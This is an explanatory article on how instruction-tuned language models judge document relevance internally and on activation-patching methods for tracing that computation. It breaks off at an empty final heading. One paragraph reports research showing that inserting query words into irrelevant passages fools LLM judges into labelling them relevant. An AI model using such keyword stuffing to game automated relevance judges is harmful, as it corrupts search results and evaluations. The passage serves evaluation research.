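# How instruction-tuned language models pass information through their layers when judging relevance

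## What a relevance prompt asks and how a transformer processes it

A relevance judgement is a decision on whether, or how well, a document answers a query. Search engines depend on these decisions, as do researchers who compare search engines. For decades, people made careful judgements by hand while programs made rough ones by counting shared words. Large language models now do a growing part of both. An instruction-tuned model (one trained further to follow written requests) takes a document, a query and an instruction in a single prompt and answers "yes" or "no". Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* that most analyses of these models still look only at the output labels or scores. A smaller group of researchers study the model's internal computation. They try to find where the document's content enters it,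 where the model compares that content with the query, and where the comparison becomes an answer.

### Why language models judge relevance

A search over millions of documents usually takes two steps. A fast method such as BM25, which scores documents by the query words they contain, fetches perhaps a hundred candidates. A slower model, the reranker, then scores the candidates against the query and reorders them. *RankLLM* (2025), which presents a software package for reranking, credits early transformer rerankers with showing how much processing the query and document together improves a system.

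Evaluation requires many of the same decisions. A test collection consists of documents, queries and labels recording which documents are relevant to which queries. The labels traditionally come from paid assessors, the best known of whom work for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared these assessors with UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of a labelling method that Microsoft's Bing had used since late 2022. UMBRELA, running on GPT-4o, labelled passages for all 301 queries of the 2024 evaluation, while the assessors, working fully by hand, labelled passages for 27. On those 27 queries, ranking 77 competing systems by each set of labels gave nearly the same order (a Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means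 identical orders). When the systems were ranked on each query separately, tau fell to 0.55. UMBRELA also graded more leniently than the assessors. It gave the top grade to 384 passages that they placed one grade lower, compared with 263 passages that received the top grade from both.

Some of that leniency may come from simple word matching. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, by Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, reports that inserting query words into random and irrelevant passages strongly swayed models toward labelling them relevant. Whatever produces a model's "yes" may therefore be partly a detector of repeated words, and an experiment that locates "relevance" inside a network may have partly located that detector.

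Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* that ranking and labelling are the same prediction, although one yields an order and the other a label. They turned eight rerankers into labellers, either by taking the generated word "true" or "false" or by applying a threshold to the score. These labellers did at least as well as UMBRELA in roughly 40 to 50 per cent of comparisons. This makes it reasonable to look for one mechanism behind both uses, though similar accuracy does not prove that they share one.

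Studies of this process repeatedly use two datasets, MS MARCO and TREC Deep Learning. MS MARCO is a Microsoft collection of search queries and web passages, with 8.8 million passages in its first version and human labels for passages that answer the queries. TREC Deep Learning, a yearly evaluation that ran from 2019 to 2023 on MS MARCO passages, has few queries (43 in 2019) but many labels for each, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The usual measure for yes-or-no labels is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of relevant documents that get a "yes"). The usual measure for rankings is nDCG@10, which adds up the grades of the first ten results, giving less weight to results further down the list, and divides the sum by the total for the best possible order.

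Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, report both measures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024 and the main subject of their experiments. Without extra training for the task, it reached an F1 of up to 0.91 on examples from MS MARCO. On the 2019 TREC queries, it raised nDCG@10 from BM25's 0.51 to 0.62. The model is small compared with the systems of late 2026, but it does the task well enough that its inner workings are worth explaining.

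### Pointwise and pairwise prompts

A pointwise prompt asks the model about the relevance of a single document, while a pairwise prompt asks which of two documents is more relevant to the query. The examples below combine the question wording of Liu and colleagues with texts that Alibaba's Qwen team publishes with its 8-billion-parameter reranker.

| Part of the prompt | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
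| Document | Document: The capital of China is Beijing. | Document 1: The capital of China is Beijing. Document 2: Gravity is a force that attracts two bodies towards each other. |
| Query | Query: What is the capital of China? | Query: What is the capital of China? |
| Instruction | Does the document answer the query? Answer "yes" or "no". | Is the first document more relevant than the second to the query? Answer "yes" or "no". |
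| Last token | The end of the marker that opens the model's reply | The end of the marker that opens the model's reply |

The correct answer to both prompts is "yes". Swapping the gravity sentence into the pointwise prompt, or exchanging the two documents in the pairwise prompt, changes that prompt's answer to "no".

The instruction sets both the format and the criterion by which a document counts as matching a query. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, therefore treat relevance as depending on the instruction, query and document together. A passage that mentions Beijing's population is on the topic of the query but does not answer it, so the reply should be yes to "Is this on the same topic?" and no to "Does this answer the query?" In Qwen's tests, omitting the task instruction typically lowered retrieval performance by 1 to 5 per cent.

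The last token has its own row because the model predicts its answer from that position. In a chat model, this token belongs to the template that wraps the user's text. Qwen's template, for example, closes the user's turn, opens the model's, and adds an empty block where written reasoning would otherwise go. These closing tokens are the same in every prompt, so any information at the last position that distinguishes Beijing from gravity must have come from elsewhere in the prompt.

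Pairwise prompts outside this research more often ask the model to name the more relevant passage. The one in *Instruction Distillation Makes Large Language Models Efficient Zero-shot Rankers* (2023) requires the answer "passage A" or "passage B". Liu and colleagues chose "yes" and "no" for both pointwise and pairwise prompts so that they could use the same two words as the measure in each. Practical systems also have to account for models reacting to the order of the documents. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) does this by asking about each pair twice, with the documents swapped the second time, and declaring a tie if the two answers conflict. Comparing every pair among 20 documents this way takes 380 prompts, while pointwise scoring takes 20.

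### From tokens to a score

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that it looks up in a table. At this stage, the vector for "Beijing" depends only on the token itself.

The vectors then pass through the layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 of them, with 32 attention heads each, 1,024 heads in all. Every layer adds two things to the vector at each position:

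h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is a token's vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention heads, and m(l) is the output of its MLP. (The formula counts layers from 1, while the labels for single heads count from 0, so L15H4 sits in the sixteenth layer. It also omits a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Written out over all L layers, it reads:

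h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L)

The final vector is thus the embedding plus a separate contribution from each component. A layer can add a vector that no other layer uses until much later, and a later layer can cancel it by adding its negative. Experimenters can single out one component because each has its own term in the sum, although changing an early term alters the inputs to all later components.

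Attention heads are the only parts that carry information from one position to another. For each token, a head computes a weight for every position it can read. It first turns the current token's vector into a shorter vector called a "query" (unrelated to the search query), and the vector at each readable position into another called a "key". It then takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales the results, and applies the softmax function, which converts them into positive weights that sum to 1. The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values", multiplies the average by a matrix, and adds the result to the current token's stream. For instance, a head at the word "capital" in the search query might put most of its weight on "capital" in the document and copy information from the stream there. The term a(l) is the sum of these results over all the heads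 in the layer.

The MLP processes each position separately and cannot read from the others. It can combine information that the attention heads have gathered there, or add associations the model learned in training, such as the link between "Beijing" and "city".

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last token by an output matrix, which yields one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A relevance judgement uses only the logits for "yes" and "no". The "yes" logit minus the "no" logit is positive when the model favours "yes", and the function 1/(1 + e^(−difference)) turns this difference into a probability. For the query about China's capital, Qwen lists a difference of 5.06 for the Beijing sentence and −14.25 for a passage on gravity, which convert to probabilities of about 0.994 and less than one in a million. The difference can be used to rank documents,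 and its sign to label each one as relevant or not.

### The causal mask and the order of the segments

Llama and Qwen are decoder-only transformers, which predict text from left to right. A causal mask sets their attention heads' weights on later positions to zero, so each token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens.

The vector at a given position never depends on later tokens, however many layers the model has. Before the first layer, it depends only on its own token. Each layer then updates it using vectors from its own and earlier positions, which themselves depend only on tokens at or before those positions.

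In the table's pointwise prompt, the document comes before the query, so the document's tokens, such as "Beijing", cannot attend to the query. Their vectors are therefore the same in all 32 layers whether the query concerns the capital of China or the boiling point of water. The model can match the document to the query only at the query's tokens or later, in the instruction or at the last token. In the pairwise prompt, the second document's tokens can attend to the first document but not vice versa, and neither document's tokens can attend to the query. *HeadRank* (2026), which ranks passages by the attention they receive from query tokens, places documents before the query for this reason.

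*DoPR* (2026) saves work by computing compressed internal states for each document in advance, storing them, and reusing them for any query. This is possible only because the states do not depend on the query.

If the query comes first instead, its vectors are identical for every candidate document, and the document's tokens can attend to the query, so matching can begin within the document. Qwen's template puts the instruction first, then the query, then the document. The vectors at the instruction and query positions therefore contain no information about the document, and an experiment that compares two runs differing only in their document will find no difference at those positions. Claims about where in a prompt the model matches the query to the document apply only to a particular order of segments.

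Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured how prompt order affects accuracy on multiple-choice reading tests with 21 decoder-only models. Average accuracy was 69.26 per cent with the passage before the question and options, and 54.54 per cent with the passage last, where the causal mask prevents the options from attending to it. Encoder-only models, which have no causal mask, showed a gap of only 0.02 points. When Ok and Lee kept the passage first but blocked attention from the options to the passage, accuracy dropped to 42.46 per cent. This is lower than with the passage last, which suggests that blocking attention in a model never trained for it also reduces accuracy in itself.

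In *miniReranker*, Fan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested relevance judgments directly, using models that process images and video as well as text. Their untuned 2-billion-parameter model scored 61.5 with the query first and 52.7 with the document first, the opposite of what the reading tests might suggest. Always placing images or video before text, whichever segment they belonged to, scored higher still, at 63.6. They attribute that advantage to training data in which images precede text. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between query-first and document-first, with scores of 71.3 and 69.6. A second experiment tested the mechanism more directly by blocking attention. The last token can read both segments, so it could in principle fetch each of them and do the comparison itself. Blocking its direct view of the first segment barely changed accuracy (61.5 to 61.0), while blocking attention between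 query and document reduced it to 5.5. Part of that drop may again be damage from the intervention, but the large contrast implies that in these models the second segment takes in information from the first before the last token reads the result.

### Three ranges of layers

The mask determines the direction in which information can move across the prompt but barely constrains which layers move it. An attention head reads the previous layer's output, so each step from one position to another takes a layer. If the query's tokens do the matching, they must read the document in one layer, and the last token must read the result in a later one. Two layers would be enough for that, and Llama has 32, so the model could match early and carry the result through many layers before using it, or do both steps in the final layers.

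Liu and colleagues propose that early layers extract information from the document and the query, middle layers bring in the instruction and use it to process relevance, and late layers form the "yes" or "no" through a small number of attention heads. They test this mainly by activation patching, which involves copying internal values from one run of the model into another and measuring how the answer changes.

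## Choosing the two prompts to compare

Activation patching compares two runs of a model, on prompts that lead it to different answers. Researchers usually copy values from one run, called the clean run, into the other, called the corrupted run, and measure how far this restores the clean run's answer. If a component produces the same value in both runs, copying it changes nothing, even if the model relies on it heavily. Patching therefore traces only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines which question the experiment can answer.

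Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the choice of prompts with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark. Comparing it with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds where the model stores the language of the prompt, and may entirely miss the components that recall the fact. Neither comparison finds a component that responds to every landmark in the same way, such as one that signals that the answer should be a place.

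The same limit applies when Liu and colleagues compare a relevant document with an irrelevant one, because both prompts contain the same query and instruction. A component that only detects a yes-or-no question behaves identically in both runs, so the experiment cannot reveal it. The values at the instruction's tokens do differ, but only because those tokens come after the document and carry information from it. To trace the effect of a prompt's wording, researchers have to vary it, as *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* does with the role assigned to the model.

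### Replaced words and random noise

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, adapted the method from research on cause and effect in fields such as medicine. A drug may act on a patient directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, which has effects of its own. Vig and colleagues treated single neurons and attention heads as intermediate steps, like the aspirin, through which a change in the prompt can affect the output. Given "The nurse said that", their model assigned a probability of 22.4 per cent to "she" and 3.1 per cent to "he", a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They then measured how much of such changes passed through each neuron or attention head. Even this one-word edit alters two things, since "man" specifies the gender and also removes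 the profession.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used noise instead of a second text. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise was set at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, enough to obscure which landmark the prompt named. Over 1,000 facts, it lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector from the noise-free run, at the subject's last token in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. Noise is convenient because it works on any prompt and doesn't require a matching text of the same length.

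Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested whether the two kinds of corruption lead to the same conclusions. For factual recall, they wrote 145 pairs of prompts in which one subject replaced another with the same number of tokens, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. With noise, the effect of restoring MLPs in GPT-2 XL peaked clearly around layer 16. This peak was two to five times higher than with word replacement, where it was hardly visible. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement gave the more concentrated result.

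Zhang and Nanda's second test suggests why noise can mislead. GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", partly through a group of heads that copy a name to the answer. In ordinary sentences, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the correct answer, and the heads still work normally with the names swapped. Adding noise to the second "John" instead makes them split their attention almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring an earlier group of heads that steers them recovered the whole logit difference under replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half under noise (0.49). Noise had apparently damaged the mechanism as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but they recommend replacement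 wherever a suitable text exists.

They also found that the results depend on which word is replaced. Changing the second "John" missed most of the name-copying heads, whereas changing the first two names revealed all three with almost every technique.

Noise has a further drawback for relevance judgements. A model may well answer "no" to a scrambled document, but it may not use the same steps as when it rejects a readable passage that fails to answer the query. Researchers in this area have mostly used a second real document or edited the first instead.

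### Adding one query term

In *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) chose a very small edit. They studied TAS-B, a retriever with six layers of 12 heads that converts the query and the document into separate vectors and compares the vectors to score the pair. They measured this score because TAS-B takes no instruction and doesn't answer "yes" or "no". They wanted to trace the classical search rule that, of two documents of equal length, the one that contains a query term more often should score higher.

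For the query "average snowfall nyc", Chen and colleagues would append "snowfall" to a document in one run and the filler word "a" in the other, which keeps the number of tokens equal. *MechIR* (2025), a software framework for such experiments, uses the same kind of padded baseline. Chen and colleagues edited the top 100 documents for each of about 6,800 MS MARCO queries and kept the 100 queries whose scores changed most. This selection avoids pairs whose scores barely differ, such as those in which the added query term is "the", but it also limits the results to queries on which an extra word has an unusually large effect.

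Patching the outputs of four heads (L0H9, L1H6, L2H3 and L3H8) recovered more than the full gain in score. In the two earliest heads, the added word attended mainly to other occurrences of itself. In the last two layers, the information moved to a summary token that TAS-B uses to build the document's vector. The four heads had a strong effect on the top tenth of documents for each query and almost none on the bottom tenth, so they seem to amplify signs of relevance already present.

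Two replications followed, both from the University of Amsterdam and with one author in common. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu, 2025) and *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (van Marken and Petcu, 2025) confirmed that patching can localise term-frequency information in TAS-B and that this information reaches the summary token in the late layers. Both reused the original queries, so they tested the experiment more than the selection of those queries.

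The finding about the four heads replicated less well. Savolainen and colleagues found the same four when they appended the term. When they put it at the start of the document, values across the heads fell close to zero, and three of the four had the lowest values. In Spanish and Chinese, the pattern across tokens resembled the English one, but no heads stood out, perhaps because TAS-B was trained on English text. Van Marken and Petcu found that the original code put the filler word, "a", in a different place than the paper described. Correcting its position changed which components looked important. L3H8 dropped out, leaving three heads, and much of the effect moved from earlier occurrences of the query term to the added word itself.

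Van Marken and Petcu also cast doubt on a negative result. Chen and colleagues had tried the reverse edit, replacing every occurrence of a query term with filler, and found no important heads. They thought this might be because the heads only amplify existing relevance. But the chosen term occurred in only 1,029 of the documents, about a tenth, so the two texts in most pairs were identical and patching could not show which heads mattered.

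Even appending the term lowered the score in about 8 per cent of pairs, contrary to the rule. For those pairs the scale is reversed, because the run that supplies the supposedly better values has the lower score. Savolainen and colleagues had the same problem and advise selecting pairs for which the model's scores follow the rule.

TAS-B never processes the query and the document together, so these experiments cannot show how a model compares them. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, applied similar edits to a 12-layer reranker that reads both. They appended either the query term "Quebec" or the related word "Toronto" to sentences such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada". In separate tests, they changed pronouns back into the query term one at a time, or lengthened the document with unrelated sentences. The query term and the related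 word acted through the same four heads in layer 10, and their effects were almost perfectly correlated (0.9996). This suggests that the reranker's matching process detects more than repeated strings. However, some of this agreement was expected, because Lu and colleagues chose related words whose embeddings in the reranker were similar to the query term's.

### One query in both designs

Liu and colleagues make a much larger change. For each query, they take a passage that people labelled relevant and a negative sampled from BM25's top 100 results. The clean pointwise prompt contains the relevant passage, and the corrupted prompt replaces it with the negative. The table applies both designs to the snowfall query. The airport passage is invented, but it shares two words with the query, so BM25 could plausibly retrieve something like it.

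| | Adding a term | Swapping the document |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC. snowfall | The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC. |
| Corrupted text | The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC. a | Snowfall closed two NYC airports on Monday, and airlines cancelled 900 flights. |
| Relevance | Same: both texts answer the query | Changes from relevant to irrelevant |
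| Topic | Same | From climate to a single storm |
| Wording | One word differs | Nearly every word differs; "snowfall" and "NYC" move |
| Facts | Same | From a yearly average to closures and cancellations |
| Style | Nearly the same | From reference text to news |

Adding a term doesn't change relevance, so a model such as Llama, when prompted to judge whether the document answers the query, should output "yes" for both prompts, leaving little difference for a patch to restore. Adding a term suits a retriever with a continuous score, and it isolates one cue that the retriever uses. Swapping the document reverses the answer, but it also changes the topic, wording, facts and style. If the model uses style as a clue, a component that distinguishes news from reference text could restore part of the "yes".

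BM25 negatives reduce some of these differences. A random passage about tax law would contain few of the query's words, so counting shared words could distinguish it from the relevant passage. Passages from BM25's top 100 share at least some vocabulary with the query, though the amount varies from pair to pair.

The pairwise version controls for more. Both prompts contain the same two passages, with the relevant one first in the clean run and second in the corrupted run. The prompts therefore have the same topics, words, facts and styles overall, and a component that only counts query words across the whole prompt gives the same result for both. But the text at any given document position is still completely different. Copying everything at those positions from the clean run into the corrupted run amounts to putting the passages back in their original order, whether or not the copied values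 contain any comparison between them.

### Length, missing labels and sampling

Patching copies values position by position, so corresponding parts of the two prompts need the same number of tokens. Liu and colleagues cut the longer document to the length of the shorter one, which can remove the text that made a document relevant. Suppose a 100-token passage on New York's climate gives the snowfall figure in its last sentence, and the irrelevant passage has 60 tokens. After the cut, the climate passage no longer answers the query, and an accurate model should reply "no" in both runs.

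Choosing passages of equal length would avoid cutting any text but would discard many pairs. Padding the shorter passage would also keep all the text, but it would add another difference between the runs. TAS-B's score fell consistently only after Savolainen and colleagues doubled the length of documents by adding the irrelevant word "guantanamo". At least for that model, a little padding probably matters less than cutting out the answer.

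A second problem is that some passages labeled as negatives may be relevant. People have judged only a fraction of MS MARCO's passages, and unjudged relevant passages are most likely to appear at the top of a BM25 ranking. A negative for the snowfall query might state that Central Park gets about 30 inches of snow a year. The model would then be right to say "yes" to it, and the pair would compare two good answers. Liu and colleagues describe no step for removing such passages. Researchers could have people check the negatives, or use passages that assessors graded 0 in TREC Deep Learning, though the second option would leave far fewer queries.

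A simpler safeguard is to keep only pairs for which the model gives the expected answer to both prompts. Llama's F1 of 0.91 on 200 examples, half of them relevant, corresponds to about 18 errors if the mistakes fall evenly on both halves. Pairs containing such errors may have a small or reversed gap between the runs, and dividing by a small gap inflates the measured effect of a patch. After filtering, however, the results describe only cases that the model judges correctly.

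Liu and colleagues drew 100 queries at random from MS MARCO and, to check the results, another 100 from Natural Questions, a second collection of search questions. They limited the number to save computation. Testing each of Llama's 1,024 heads on 100 prompts takes 102,400 patched runs for a single choice of token position. For large effects, 100 queries are probably enough. If a head's effect varies across queries with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 100 has a standard error of 0.03 and a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.06. An average effect of 0.35 would be clearly different from zero, but heads averaging 0.10 and 0.07 would be hard to rank. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts in their test with names.

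The clean answer in both of Liu and colleagues' designs is always "yes", so any disturbance that favours "yes" would be mistaken for restored relevance. Copying a value into an unfamiliar context can cause such a disturbance. Reversing the direction for half the pairs would expose this error, since copying from the irrelevant document's run should then push the answer toward "no". In the pairwise prompt, half the questions could ask whether the *second* document is more relevant, so that the same order of passages requires the opposite answer. Zhang and Nanda's name sentences already have this balance, because each corrupted sentence is an equally ordinary example of the task.

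### Separating relevance from document identity

A document swap traces both which document the model has read and whether that document is relevant. In Liu and colleagues' pointwise prompt, the document comes before the query, so the causal mask keeps information about the query from reaching the document's tokens. A patch at those tokens can therefore restore information about the document but not a judgement about its relevance, and the large early-layer effects that Liu and colleagues found there must reflect the document's content. A patched value can contain the result of comparing the document with the query only from the query's tokens onward, and even there it may contain document content passed along from earlier tokens.

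Liu and colleagues defend the swap by arguing that earlier patching studies could change a noun and get a different answer, but queries and documents vary so much that changing a few words is rarely enough to alter a document's relevance. This is persuasive as a general point. Deleting a word or two from a long passage on New York's winters will usually leave it relevant, and when a topic match is spread over many sentences, replacing a single word won't remove it.

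There are exceptions, though, especially among queries with short factual answers. Changing "NYC" to "Boston" in the snowfall sentence makes it useless for the original query but keeps its style, word count and nearly all its wording. Pairs like this would cover only relevance that depends on a single name or fact, but they would show whether the components found by the full swap still matter when almost everything else stays fixed.

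Small edits can also introduce confounds. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) tested five retrievers on documents that differed in one gendered or neutral word. The heads they found also carried information about matching terms. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", replacing "partner" in the document with a gendered word both changes the gender and removes a query word. Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to use several kinds of corrupted prompt applies equally to small and large edits.

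A more general control varies the query and the document together. Take two similar queries, each with a passage that answers it (the Boston figure is invented):

| | Query: average snowfall nyc | Query: average snowfall boston |
|---|---|---|
| The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC. | yes | no |
| The average snowfall is 110 cm per year in Boston. | no | yes |

Each passage and each query now appears once with "yes" and once with "no", so neither alone predicts the answer. Write LD(d, q) for the model's logit difference on document d and query q. The part that depends on the match is

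[LD(NYC, nyc) − LD(Boston, nyc)] − [LD(NYC, boston) − LD(Boston, boston)]

If the model rates the New York passage as more relevant whatever the query, that bias adds the same amount to both brackets and cancels. Comparing the two prompts in the top row is also useful on its own, because both start with the same passage and all differences begin at the query. Document identity therefore cannot explain any effect in that comparison, although query identity still can.

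Another control replaces one relevant passage with another, which changes the document but keeps the verdict. Components that respond strongly to this swap are tracking something other than relevance. The experimenter should report the raw change in the logit difference, without normalizing it, because the gap between two "yes" runs is too small to divide by.

The most direct test moves a value between unrelated prompts. An experimenter could copy the output of a late head at the last token from the relevant snowfall prompt into a run on an irrelevant passage about tax law. Facts about snow should not help the model answer "yes" to a question about tax. If the answer moves toward "yes", the value probably contains a general verdict, or at least an instruction to output that word. The two documents can differ in length because the value is copied only at the last token.

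Crossed sets are easy to build from MS MARCO, since any two labelled query–passage pairs make one. But the two queries need to be as similar as the ones about New York and Boston, because if they were unrelated, shared words alone would usually identify the right passage. This means selecting the pairs carefully and ending up with fewer sets.

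## Patching an activation and measuring the effect

The experimenter runs the model three times on the two prompts. The clean run uses the prompt with the relevant document, and the experimenter saves the internal values under test. The corrupted run uses the prompt with the irrelevant document. The patched run uses the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place the experimenter replaces the model's value with the one saved from the clean run. All later layers then compute from this altered state. If the answer moves towards "yes", the copied value probably carried information that distinguishes the two documents and that later layers use.

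### The indirect effect

Liu and colleagues measure the answer in each run by the logit difference (LD), the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit. They then express the effect of a patch as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

IE = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

An indirect effect of 0 means that the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means that it restored the clean logit difference. In an invented pair, the clean difference is 4.0, the corrupted difference is −2.0 and the patched difference is 0.1. The gap between clean and corrupted is 6.0 and the patch raised the difference by 2.1, so the indirect effect is 2.1/6.0 = 0.35.

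The patched model now answers "yes", though only just. If the two runs had given 2.0 and −4.0, the same shift of 2.1 would still have scored 0.35, but the model would have answered "no", with a difference of −1.9. Counting flipped answers would treat the first case as a success and the second as a failure. Using probabilities also distorts the comparison, because the same shift changes a probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. The patch in the first example raises the probability of "yes" (relative to "no") from 0.12 to 0.53, a gain of 41 percentage points, whereas adding 2.1 to the clean run's 4.0 would raise it by less than two points. The indirect effect in the first example would be 0.47 if computed from probabilities.

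Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because each component adds a vector to the residual stream, which changes the logits by roughly the same amount whatever their starting values. The choice of metric can change conclusions about which locations matter. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL during factual recall, the subject's last token stood out more when they measured probability than when they measured logit difference, whether they corrupted the input by replacing words or by adding noise.

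A patch can also score well on the logit difference by disrupting the model's computation. The corrupted run in the example favours "no" by 2.0, so a patch that merely erased this preference would bring the difference to 0 and score 2.0/6.0, or 0.33, almost as much as the 0.35 above. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits. A higher "yes" logit is better evidence of restored relevance than a lower "no" logit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also recommends patching in unrelated states as a control. For a relevance experiment, these could come from a prompt that asks for no judgement. If they restore as much of the logit difference as the clean values do, the effect has little to do with relevance.

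### Small gaps, overshoots and sums

Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs makes prompts comparable, but the score becomes unreliable when the gap is small. If the clean run gives a difference of 0.4 and the corrupted run 0.2, a patch that raises the difference by 0.3 scores 1.5. The same change would score 0.05 in the first example, where the gap is 6. One pair with a small gap can therefore dominate an average. Suppose a patch scores 0.35 on the first pair and lowers the difference by 0.3 on the second, which scores −1.5. The mean score is about −0.58, although the patch moved the logits towards "yes" by 1.8 in total. Dividing the total change by the total gap gives 1.8/6.2, or about 0.29.

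Setting a minimum logit difference can avoid the problem. Liu and Chen (2026) study patching on grammar and pronoun tasks in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They keep only pairs that the model answers correctly with a logit difference of more than 1 in either direction. The two logit differences in a pair have opposite signs, so the gap between them is always larger than 2.

Even when the gap is reasonably large, the ratio can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is negative when a patch pushes the model further towards "no", and it exceeds 1 when the patch overshoots the clean run. Overshooting is common where some components work against the right answer. If the supporting components account for +8 of the gap and the opposing ones for −2, the gap is 6, and restoring only the supporting ones gives a ratio of 8/6, or 1.33. This is how the four heads in TAS-B could recover more than the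 full gain in score. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that restoring half the supporting components and none of the opposing ones can look like full recovery, so a ratio of 1 doesn't show that a list of components is complete.

The effects of patching components separately also may not add up to the effect of patching them together, most simply because components form chains. If restoring one head makes a later head produce its clean output, patching either head may give a score of 0.5, and patching both may still give 0.5. Redundancy and cancellation can also make the sum differ from the joint effect. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effect of a joint patch equals the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every pair and every larger group.

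One such interaction occurs in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing "John gave a book to" with the right name. Earlier research had identified 26 of the model's 144 heads as the circuit for this task. In a clean run, replacing the outputs of those 26 heads with values from a corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Replacing all 144 lowered it by 3.68, which is less than the sum of the two effects (6.19) and less than the effect of replacing the circuit alone. The 118 heads helped the model while the circuit worked, but pushed it towards the wrong name once the circuit was disrupted. Likewise, adding up the indirect effects of Llama's heads, or of its layers, would not give the share of a relevance judgement that they explain together.

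### What to copy, and where

The same formula applies to several kinds of internal value, but a high score means something different for each.

| Copied value | What it contains | What a large effect suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after a layer | Everything that has accumulated at the position so far | The useful information has reached this position by this layer |
| Attention output of a layer | The sum of what the layer's heads bring in | This layer moves useful information to the position |
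| MLP output of a layer | What the MLP adds after transforming the vector there | This layer adds or reshapes useful information |
| Output of one head | That head's share of the attention output | The head carries part of the information |
| Attention scores of one head | How strongly the head reads each position | It matters where the head looks |

Two residual-stream patches can be used to check the software. In the pointwise prompt, the inputs to the two runs differ only in the document tokens, so copying the clean run's embeddings at all document positions reproduces that run and must give a score of exactly 1. Copying the stream at the last token after the final layer must also give a score of 1, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone. In the layers between, the score should fall at the document positions and rise at the last token as later positions receive information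 from the document.

Liu and colleagues patch the outputs of attention, MLPs and single heads instead. These scores measure the effect of what one layer adds to the stream, and they are usually smaller because the rest of the stream stays corrupted. They still don't isolate what the layer itself computes. The saved output of a head in layer 15 comes from a run in which layers 0 to 14 all processed the relevant document. If an earlier layer had already judged the document's relevance and the head only copied that judgment to the last token, patching the head could restore the whole answer.

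Patching attention scores changes where a head reads but not the content there, so it needs particular care when the documents differ. In the snowfall example from the previous section, the fifth word is "75" in the relevant passage and "airports" in the irrelevant one. If each word were one token, clean scores that made a head read the snowfall figure would make it read "airports" in the patched run. The patch might then have a small effect only because that position held a different word.

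The experimenter must also choose which token positions to patch. Liu and colleagues use four: all document tokens, all query tokens, all instruction tokens, and the last token. Patching a 100-token document replaces 100 vectors, while patching the last token replaces one, so a higher score for the document does not mean that its individual tokens are more important. Because of the causal mask, only values copied from the query's tokens onwards can contain the result of comparing the document with the query.

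Layers can also be patched in groups. In some of their tests, Zhang and Nanda restored a window of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. This can reveal a contribution spread over several layers whose individual effects are too small to notice, but a peak at layer 16 then reflects the combined effect of the whole window.

*Path patching* gives a finer result by letting the copied value reach only one chosen later component. Suppose head A influences the answer and head B reads from A. A may act only through B, or it may act directly on the output while B amplifies its effect. Ordinary patches on A and B can give the same scores in both cases, but a patch restricted to A's direct path to the output has an effect only in the second. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching the residual stream first, then smaller components, and paths last.

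### Restoring and corrupting

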